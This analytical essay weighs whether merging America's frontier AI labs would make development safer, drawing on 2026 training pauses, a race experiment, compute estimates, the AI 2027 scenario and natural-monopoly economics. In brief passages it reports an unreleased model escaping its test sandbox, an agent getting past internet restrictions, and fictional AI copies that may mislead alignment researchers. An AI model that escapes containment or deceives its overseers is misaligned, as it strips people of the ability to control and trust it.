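The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer absurdly small. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level that worries him, in which case the 14-day waiting periods would add only 12 weeks.

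OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument about rivals. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree to a common limit on capability until they could monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that labs taking more precautions would not fall behind. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported them as saying that OpenAI had paused its own training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. They also defended commercial competition as a limit on the concentration of power, so they proposed common rules for separate companies.

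These statements are convenient for the companies that make them. A lab that says it cannot slow down alone has an excuse for continuing, and rules agreed among the leaders could keep smaller firms out. Yildirim reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". An agreement that preserves everyone's position also benefits a leader more than a follower. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down.

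### What the labs held back in 2026

Delaying a model is better evidence that a lab takes safety seriously than publishing an essay, because the lab can lose money or its lead. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to the Tech Trenches commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so.

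*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, TIME, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where the company tested it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

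OpenAI went further in September and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* linked the decision to several security failures, including one in which an agent got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI said the pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. At the start of December, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

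Late in September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the new model had done worse in safety tests.

In November, Anthropic announced another delay, moving pre-training of its next model from that month to January. The delay was at least six weeks, and the company said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed full internal use of one. Amodei wrote that no security incident caused the training delay. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

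Rivals kept releasing models instead of waiting for the labs that paused. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last of them led a ranking of coding agents, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. The labs that paused also kept releasing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within days of restarting its largest run, and Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

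OpenAI's pauses followed failures that any developer would have reason to fix, even one with no competitors. Anthropic's November delay is a cleaner test because the company says no incident prompted it. But Anthropic still had a commercial motive, since better security protects model weights that are expensive to produce.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the dates. Nobody else saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches objected, and nobody outside the company will see the training begin. The same article gives one reason to believe there was a delay. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

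A rough calculation (not Gan's) shows how unusual such a delay would be in his model. With three labs and his illustrative figures, a lab accepts a one-month delay only if that delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost three percentage points. A six-week delay would have to lower it by about four. Perhaps Anthropic's leaders think the danger is that large, or care about more than the firm's future profits. Starting pre-training late may also hurt the company much less than finishing late, especially if it can keep improving and selling its existing models.

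### An experiment on falling behind

Company decisions have many causes, so the effect of a rival is hard to isolate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played, in pairs, a game much simpler than the real AI race.

In each round, a player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved the player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But each Unsafe choice raised that player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After the fifth round, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round, so players could not plan around a known final round.

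The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of each player's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The remaining findings are more tentative because they come from patterns the researchers looked for afterward.

An opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just done so.

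Falling behind had a less consistent effect. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third in one analysis, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In another analysis, which did not account for the player's opening move, the effect was smaller and not significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more inclined to choose it again. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence.

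The experiment also cannot show what a merger would do, because every player had exactly one opponent and there was no group without a rival for comparison. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The results do suggest that people respond to a competitor's visible choices, whether risky or safe. Players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it.

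Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated how strategies would spread among players who copied more successful ones. In their reference case, always playing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. When it was 90%, the best strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent's moves.

### When labs compete to be safer

A race to the top also depends on labs watching their rivals. It requires that outsiders can see which labs are safer, that customers or staff care about the difference, and that they have other labs to choose from. There is better evidence that staff choose labs for safety than that customers do, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

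Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits had joined because of one of its responsible practices. He said he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the effect was usually good but suspected that some candidates cite safety because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other labs to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

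People who leave a lab can also put pressure on it. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's more cautious stance in September to resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and the security incidents. After a merger, staff could still resign and speak out, but there would be no other American frontier lab to hire them.

Amodei claimed only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, which suggests a conflict between safety and commercial success. Anthropic was nevertheless profitable for two consecutive quarters while, in Karpf's words, "beating OpenAI at its own game". A company can evidently have a reputation for caution and still succeed commercially, but that does not show that customers were paying for caution.

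Labs copy safety measures that outsiders can see. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its 2023 safety policy, and that some companies added filters against biological weapons similar to its own. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's rewrite of its policy but agreed that the company had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs.

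Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators soon after Amodei announced it, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported. In October Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's findings appeared the following month. But according to Zvi, the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A single project would have no American competitor to hide its methods from, though it would still need to guard them against foreign spies.

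A lab can adopt most of these measures without losing much time. Anthropic made the same distinction when it promised to copy a competitor's better safeguard but not necessarily to delay for it, and it withdrew the promise that could have set it back by months.

A race to the top can also speed up development. Amodei acknowledged that a lab can do more to pull others towards better practices when it leads, and that staying ahead accelerates the whole field. A company following this strategy therefore has a safety argument for building more capable models, which is a problem if the pace of development is the main danger.

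### Which pressures a merger would remove

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay can use up much of a lead over another American lab, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The strongest argument for a merger from the labs' recent conduct is that it would remove the closest competitors, so a short delay would use up much less of the lead.

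Longer delays raise the concern that China could catch up. Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also insisted that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A single American project would face the same concern. Zvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. If he is right, the labs could give up some of that lead now under a common rule.

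Governments have shown little interest in slowing AI development. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's appeal as a "Cold War playbook". A project under federal control would answer to a president who has rejected slowing down.

Investors also put pressure on the labs, and rivalry makes that pressure worse. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, and Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. After a private merger, shareholders would still want growth, but they could not move their money to another American frontier lab when theirs delayed a model.

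It is hard to tell how strongly investors punish delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 to 8% on the morning Amodei announced the training run's postponement, although they had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the delay. Public ownership would take private shareholders out of the decision, but the government would still have to decide how much delay to accept.

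## What pooling compute, staff and safety research would gain

A merger would combine chips, researchers and safety tools that are now split among five companies. The extra chips would speed up development if the merged lab divided them between tasks as the separate companies did, but the lab would have to give up some of that speed for the chips to make development safer.

### What competing labs pay for separately

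Each frontier lab pre-trains its own large models, partly on the same public text. Before a big training run, the lab trains many small models to learn which design will work. Labs keep most of these results secret, so several may run the same failed experiment. They also build separate safety tools, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block help with biological weapons, and software that monitors AI agents.

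OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including roughly $8 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion that year under an accounting heading that mostly covers shared AI research. Nobody outside the labs knows how much of this work overlaps. Some repetition is useful because a second lab may try an idea that the first rejected.

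OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research. Most of the rest served customers, and a merged lab would still need those chips if it kept the customers.

### How much compute a merger would bring together

The best-known estimate for a national project is Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI. It assumes that the government consolidates private compute and spends up to $244 billion a year, the same share of national output as the Apollo programme at its peak. By the end of 2027, such a project could have had computing power equal to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and trained a model with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

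Consolidation alone, without faster power plant construction, would have given the largest project four or five times as much compute. Berg and Ho thought this would allow larger training runs about a year earlier.

Private spending has since exceeded the budget they imagined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres at almost $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American output, compared with 0.8% for Apollo at its peak. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have five to six gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

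Berg and Ho estimated that their project would need only 7.4 gigawatts, but that looks too low, partly because they reduced the chips' power needs to reflect 40% utilisation. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need almost 30 gigawatts, though newer chips are more efficient.

Epoch AI has also estimated what each lab could use at the end of 2025:

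| Lab | Millions of H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.60–0.70 |

Together the five labs had about 6.2 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If Google DeepMind's true figure were at the top of its range, it would be the largest lab, and the combined total would be 2.8 times its share. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so a merger would have given it roughly 11 months of growth at once. This gain would come only once, because afterwards the pool could grow no faster than the supply of new chips.

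Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so merging those two labs would mostly combine rental contracts. The labs also use different chips. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia's, Google mostly uses its own, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably used about half the power in Anthropic's data centres.

Labs can also rent chips from rivals without merging. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. xAI kept its own lab and planned to expand Colossus 2.

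### A fictional consolidation

AI 2027, a forecast in story form published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and three others, describes such a transfer in detail but does not recommend it.

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the leading American lab, a fictional company called OpenBrain, shuts down a dangerous model in October 2027. Its replacement is easier for people to monitor but speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. A Chinese lab is about two months behind. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the frontier projects of its five strongest American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders do not sue, and they accept token payments in return for a role in the merged project.

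OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. American companies hold about 70%, but Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the other 20 points are scattered among small clusters, tied up in critical uses or too hard to secure. These percentages are consistent. The five rivals together give up 30 points, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects the two or three largest developers to hold 15 to 20% each.

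The leader's starting share looks high compared with actual figures. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 11% of that, and the five American labs together had about 39%. If companies take longer to install chips than this estimate assumes, the shares could be 15% and 51%. If leading labs expand their compute a third faster than the world as a whole, as in an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI's share would rise from 11% to about 17% by the middle of 2027.

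AI 2027 was more accurate about the scale of the industry. Its leading lab has six gigawatts of power and $40 billion in compute costs in 2026, both close to OpenAI's figures.

### Using the extra compute for speed or for caution

Gan's arrival formula is the basis for the earlier estimate that pooling three equal labs' chips would shorten an 18-month takeoff to about 12.5 months. Gan does not apply the formula to a merger, but doing so takes only three steps.

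1. Research output rises with the square root of compute. Three times the compute therefore makes research about 1.7 times as fast at any given level of capability.
2. Dividing 18 months by 1.7 gives about 10.4 months, which is too short. Compute in the model doubles every six months, so a lab that finishes early does less of its work on the larger stock of chips that arrives later.
3. With that growth included, the new length T satisfies 2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1)/√3. The right-hand side is about 2.06, so T is about 12.5 months.

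The period would shorten to just under 12 months with the multiple of 3.5 from the table of labs, or to a little over 13 months with the multiple of 2.5 in AI 2027.

If the merged lab instead kept the 18-month schedule and cut capability research from half of its chips to a sixth, it would free a third of its chips, as many as one of the original labs had in total.

How much the freed chips would improve safety depends on whether safety knowledge grows with the amount of compute a lab spends on safety or only with the share. Gan assumes that only the share matters, so a lab three times as large learns no faster at the same share. He lists this as a limit of the model. The last column below assumes instead that the amount matters, with the same diminishing returns. The risks are rough calculations from his formulas, not results he reports, and they start from his illustrative figure of 75%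 for three separate labs.

| What the merged lab does | Length of takeoff | Risk if only the safety share counts | Risk if the amount counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps 50% for capability and 5% for safety | 12.5 months | 85% | 74% |
| Cuts capability to 17% and gives the freed chips to customers | 18 months | 75% | 57% |
| Cuts capability to 17% and gives the freed chips to safety | 18 months | 36% | 13% |

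A merged lab that divides its compute the same way as the separate labs is more dangerous than they are in one case. In the other, where the amount of safety compute counts, it is about as dangerous, because the extra learning barely makes up for the lost months. The large reductions in danger come from holding the pace down and moving the spare chips to safety research. A merged lab that could also take longer than 18 months would reduce the danger further.

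### More safety work while labs keep racing

Supporters of a merger also argue that it would concentrate safety resources. A government could instead require each lab to spend more on safety without merging them, and Gan calculates what that would achieve:

| Safety share at every lab | Capability share when three labs race | Risk when they race | Risk under a joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
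| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

If the labs are racing, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. The labs cancel part of the benefit by racing faster, and at 25% they put all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. If they decide the pace jointly and keep the safety share at 5%, the risk falls by 69 points. Raising the share to 25% then lowers the risk by less than two more points.

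In this model, most of a merger's benefit comes from having one decision about speed, which a common rule could also provide.

Labs could also share safety findings, which would make each unit of safety work produce more knowledge. In Gan's model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by raising their capability share to 61%, and the risk would be 66%. Across the improvements he tries, up to a doubling of productivity, faster racing cancels between about a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

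### Whether safety research lacks chips or ideas

The value of pooled compute depends on how much a lack of compute limits safety research. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting level needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, giving safety research five times its share of compute produces only about 1.6 times as much knowledge a month. A higher return to compute would strengthen the case for pooling.

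AI agents that do alignment research could raise the return on pooled compute. They can run many experiments at once, so a lab with more chips could test more ideas. Using agents works best on problems where a program can score the answer. It works less well when researchers cannot agree on what counts as success, or when the agents might mislead them.

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine the second situation in the scenario's other ending, where OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers inside its secure project and a very large number of AI copies. The copies write experiments quickly, but the humans cannot trust them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. Progress is then limited by human judgement, and extra chips do little to help.

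Pooling people might help more in that case. When Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote, each frontier company had between zero and a few dozen researchers working on how to align superhuman systems, so even a few transfers could change a team. In the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside specialists, which increases its expertise fivefold and makes groupthink less likely. But this happens in October, a month before the companies' compute is combined, and OpenBrain recruits the specialists without buying another lab. The gain in staff therefore doesn't depend on the merger in this scenario, though the scenario is not evidence that five times the expertise would solve the problem.

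### What happened when Google combined two labs

Google has already merged two leading AI research groups. It bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 but ran it separately from Google Brain, its own research team in California. Both groups trained large language models. DeepMind built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's researchers built PaLM. This duplication under one owner supports Forethought's warning that teams inside a single project could still race each other.

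In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis became its head, and Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, became Google's chief scientist. The new division announced its first Gemini models that December. Google moved more model-building and responsible-AI teams into the division in April 2024 and the Gemini app team that October.

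Some prominent people left around the time of the merger. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind to help found the French company Mistral. Neither departure shows that the merger drove people away, since rivals and investors were competing hard for AI researchers.

The merged lab has stayed at or near the frontier without clearly pulling ahead. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that it trailed OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents but was still competitive. By November, Google claimed first place in one ranking of coding agents.

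It is hard to say how much of this record the merger explains, because spending and compute also grew. Alphabet's spending in the accounting category that includes shared AI research rose from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $16.8 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's compute nearly quadrupled during 2025. Google's leaders also saw ChatGPT as a threat to the search business, so they had reason to hurry with or without a merger.

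Combining OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would probably be harder than merging Brain and DeepMind, which already had the same owner and could use the same chips. The three labs have different shareholders, suppliers and safety policies. Google's experience suggests that two large research groups can merge and release a competitive model within eight months. It provides little evidence about whether a merged lab would slow down, because Google DeepMind was still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

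## Whether frontier AI is heading toward one firm anyway

If competition will eventually leave only one frontier lab, there is a case for merging the labs early. A planned merger could come with conditions on safety and access, while an unplanned monopoly would belong to whichever company won. This argument fails if several labs can survive. Rising training costs push the industry towards fewer labs, but the evidence so far suggests a small group, with no single firm far ahead of the rest.

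### Why one firm could serve the market more cheaply

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Railways are the usual example, because a second line beside the first nearly doubles the cost of track without taking passengers anywhere new.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of an AI model into three parts. Pre-training is very expensive, but a lab pays for it once per model. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, costs much less. Answering each request is cheap by comparison, and the lab can copy the weights onto as many chips as it needs without retraining the model.

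Suppose training a model costs 10 and serving each million customers costs 1. One firm with 10 million customers spends 20. Two firms that split those customers spend 30, because each trains its own model. With 100 million customers, the totals are 110 and 120, so one firm is still cheaper, but the two firms now spend only about 9% more instead of 50% more.

The Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania argues that the firm with the most users collects the most data about what they want, which improves its model and attracts more users. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), he claims only that some applications are natural monopolies, mainly those with very high development and computing costs and a strong data feedback effect. He wants governments to regulate such firms' prices and services, as they did with railways and telephone networks.

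In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect that in some and perhaps many fields, "only one or a few" large models will emerge for each broad use, such as language or image generation. That prediction is consistent with one surviving lab or with three or four.

### How many firms the market can support

A second firm can survive even where one firm could serve the market for less, provided the market is big enough to cover both firms' costs. Suppose a frontier model costs 10 and firms share the market equally. The table shows each firm's profit, where revenue is net of the cost of answering requests.

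| Market revenue | One firm | Each of two firms | Each of three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| 25 | 15 | 2.5 | −1.7 |
| 50 | 40 | 15 | 6.7 |

If revenue is 15, two firms both lose money and one will probably leave, but if it is 25, both make a profit. The second case meets the condition in Forethought's research note, where Hadshar and Davidson argue that more projects have a reason to enter once revenue is more than double the cost of training.

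A merger would still raise total profit at 25. The two firms make 5 between them, while a merged firm would make 15 because it would train one model instead of two. Owners may therefore want to merge even when the market can support both firms.

Training costs and revenue are both growing, so the number of firms depends on which grows faster. If the cost of a model tripled from 10 to 30 while the market doubled from 25 to 50, the market could support one firm instead of two. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. At that rate, revenue would have to triple every year to support the same number of labs. They thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

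In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib say they think revenue is already large enough to cover the costs of training and running models. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5, and perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025.

Their comparison omits most of the cost of staying at the frontier. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development spending at about $19 billion that year, which is more than the company's expected revenue even before counting the cost of answering requests. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses mainly to investment in research and growth. That is reassuring if such spending will level off, but a lab that needs a better model every year has to keep paying for one. Anthropic's two consecutive profitable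 quarters are better evidence that a lab can cover its costs while competing with several rivals.

Their argument also shows only that several firms can survive. One firm might still be cheaper, because a lab that runs out of capacity can add chips and run more copies of its model without training it again. This makes AI different from the ping-pong ball factory they compare it to, where a second firm may be the cheapest way to add supply once the first factory is full.

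### What the example leaves out

The table assumes that two firms together earn as much as one would. Firms with similar products are more likely to undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of answering requests, leaving nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in November 2024. In the table's second row, a price war that cut revenue from 25 to 18 would make both firms unprofitable.

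Goldstein and Salib imagine a future with four AI companies that each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but keep only 1% as profit, because competition holds prices close to running costs. If the companies also had to pay for new models out of that 1%, each would have $100 billion a year to spend on them. Korinek and Vipra thought that, by simple extrapolation, a model could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so four companies with such thin margins might not last.

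Differences between products make it easier for competing firms to survive. Some customers prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's. Others find one model better at programming and another at mathematics, and may pay for both. Firms that sell different things don't have to match each other's prices exactly.

Investors can also fund a firm for years while it loses money. Korinek and Vipra describe how many firms entered early internet platform markets hoping to become monopolies, lost heavily, and then mostly disappeared. There may therefore be more labs today than will last. A company with another source of income can sustain losses even longer. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give away its Llama models and make it harder for other labs to charge for theirs.

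The most serious omission is that a lab can use its models to speed up its own research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. The lab with the best internal models improves them fastest, so it could keep pulling further ahead unless progress also becomes harder.

The leading lab's advantage in capability can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two labs are identical except that one is three months ahead, and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are. The second lab will reach every level of capability three months after the first, however fast both are moving. But if AI made research 20 times as fast, those three months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then take the whole market, or do something its rival could not undo, before the rival caught up.

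### How concentrated the industry is

The lead has changed hands several times. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as dominating the market with GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024 and Google took it in August, before OpenAI regained it. By that November, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on the same leaderboard. Goldstein and Salib add xAI to the companies that can plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point.

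The gaps were also small. OpenAI's top model had about a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth, on a given request. Amodei estimates that the gaps between the leading American labs are still small. Korinek and Vipra also observed that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a new company with enough money can still catch up.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what the leading labs can charge. Goldstein and Salib say that developers such as Meta and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Qwen consistently offer models that would have been at the frontier six months earlier.

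A lab that follows the leader can spend less on training, for two reasons. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year, so a frontier model from six months ago needed about half the compute of one today. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite. Together, these rates imply that a lab six months behind needs about 30% of the leader's training budget, and a lab a year behind about 9%. If the leader spends $10 billion on a training run, staying six months behind still costs about $3 billion.

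Even if other companies can cheaply build models that trail the leader's, they may not compete at the frontier. The leader has a temporary monopoly on whatever only its newest model can do, and the market could contain many good free models while only one company could afford to build the best. That company would have no American rival to race against, even though it would be far from a monopoly in the ordinary commercial sense.

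Prices have fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% within 20 months of GPT-4's release. OpenAI's o3 model later cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable and cost $1.25. These figures overstate the saving for customers whose tasks now use many more tokens. Firms fighting for survival would also cut prices, so low prices show that competition is intense but not that it will last.

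Some weaker firms have already given up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for them. None combined two of the five main American labs.

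### The monopolies that have not appeared

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) is an American non-profit think tank that applies economics to legal policy and often argues against antitrust intervention in technology markets. ICLE's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* points out that, several years into the AI boom, regulators have investigated AI companies without finding lasting market power or clear harm to competition. Barnett (2026) similarly argues in a law journal that large technology platforms face strong competition from each other and from specialised AI developers.

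ICLE's case is strongest on data. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together received 69% of spending on generative AI and Google received 7%, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra. Google and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI, which should have been very hard if user data gave the leader an unbeatable advantage. Goldstein and Salib's explanation is that labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so success depends more on designing good problems than on having the most customers.

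The evidence on cost is weaker. ICLE's *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly* cites the Chinese company's claim to have trained a leading model with about $5 million of compute. Goldstein and Salib compare that figure with the more than $100 million OpenAI had spent on GPT-4 less than two years earlier. But they acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research into how to train the model so cheaply.

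The lack of a monopoly today is also weak evidence of what will happen if costs keep rising. Korinek and Vipra write that internet platforms competed fiercely for years before a few firms came to dominate the market.

### Three arguments that one project is inevitable

Hadshar and Davidson respond to three arguments that AI development will end up in one project whatever anyone prefers. The first is economies of scale. They accept that rising costs will reduce the number of projects but see no reason for it to fall to one. Several firms can survive if revenue is high enough, even when a single firm would waste less money. Competition might also produce enough extra innovation to offset the cost of duplicated work, and antitrust law discourages monopolies.

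The possibility of a runaway leader worries them more. Once AI automates AI research, one lab might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all its rivals. They suggest three ways to prevent this:

- Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, to stop it from seeking influence illegitimately.
- The government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.
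- The leader could also have to sell other labs the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra chips.

At the rates of progress given above, effective compute grows almost twelvefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress. Open-weight models already trail the frontier by less than that, so the weight-sharing rule would matter only if one lab began to move further ahead.

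Hadshar and Davidson think measures like these could make a decisive advantage very unlikely if governments implement them well. But they also doubt that rules could restrain a powerful single project, and that doubt applies equally to a private lab that is far ahead. So governments would need to have the rules in force before any lab got that far ahead.

The remaining argument is that national security concerns will lead the government to take control of the labs. Hadshar and Davidson reply that contracts and partnerships would also give officials a large role. Even if a frightening incident persuaded Washington to merge the labs, as Aschenbrenner predicted, Washington would still be choosing one of several ways to control them.

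## Whether one lab would innovate less than several

Opponents of a merger argue that a lab without rivals would have less reason to invent. Economists have debated since the 1940s whether competition encourages innovation, and there are theories on both sides. Most of the evidence suggests that it does. Innovation suffers most clearly when an industry shrinks from a few firms to one, while a merger that leaves three or four firms seems to do much less harm.

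### Why a monopolist gains less from an invention

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what the same invention would be worth to a monopolist and to an inventor in a competitive industry. A monopolist already earns a profit from its old method, so when it adopts a better one, it gains only the difference between the new profit and the old. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

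In a hypothetical market, customers buy 100 units minus the price, and each unit costs 60 to make.

1. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. Competing firms would sell 40 units at 60 and earn nothing.
2. An invention cuts the cost to 50. The monopolist now charges 75, sells 25 units and earns 625, which is 225 more than before.
3. An inventor who licenses the same method to competing firms can charge them 10 a unit, the whole saving, on 40 units. The inventor earns 400.

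If the invention cost 300 to develop, the inventor would go ahead and the monopolist would not.

The replacement effect matters less for very large inventions. If the cost fell to 10 instead of to 50, the monopolist would gain 1,625 and the inventor 2,025, so the monopolist would gain about 80% as much. Many people expect AGI to be worth far more than today's AI products. If they are right, a lab with no rivals would have almost as strong a commercial reason to build it as a newcomer would.

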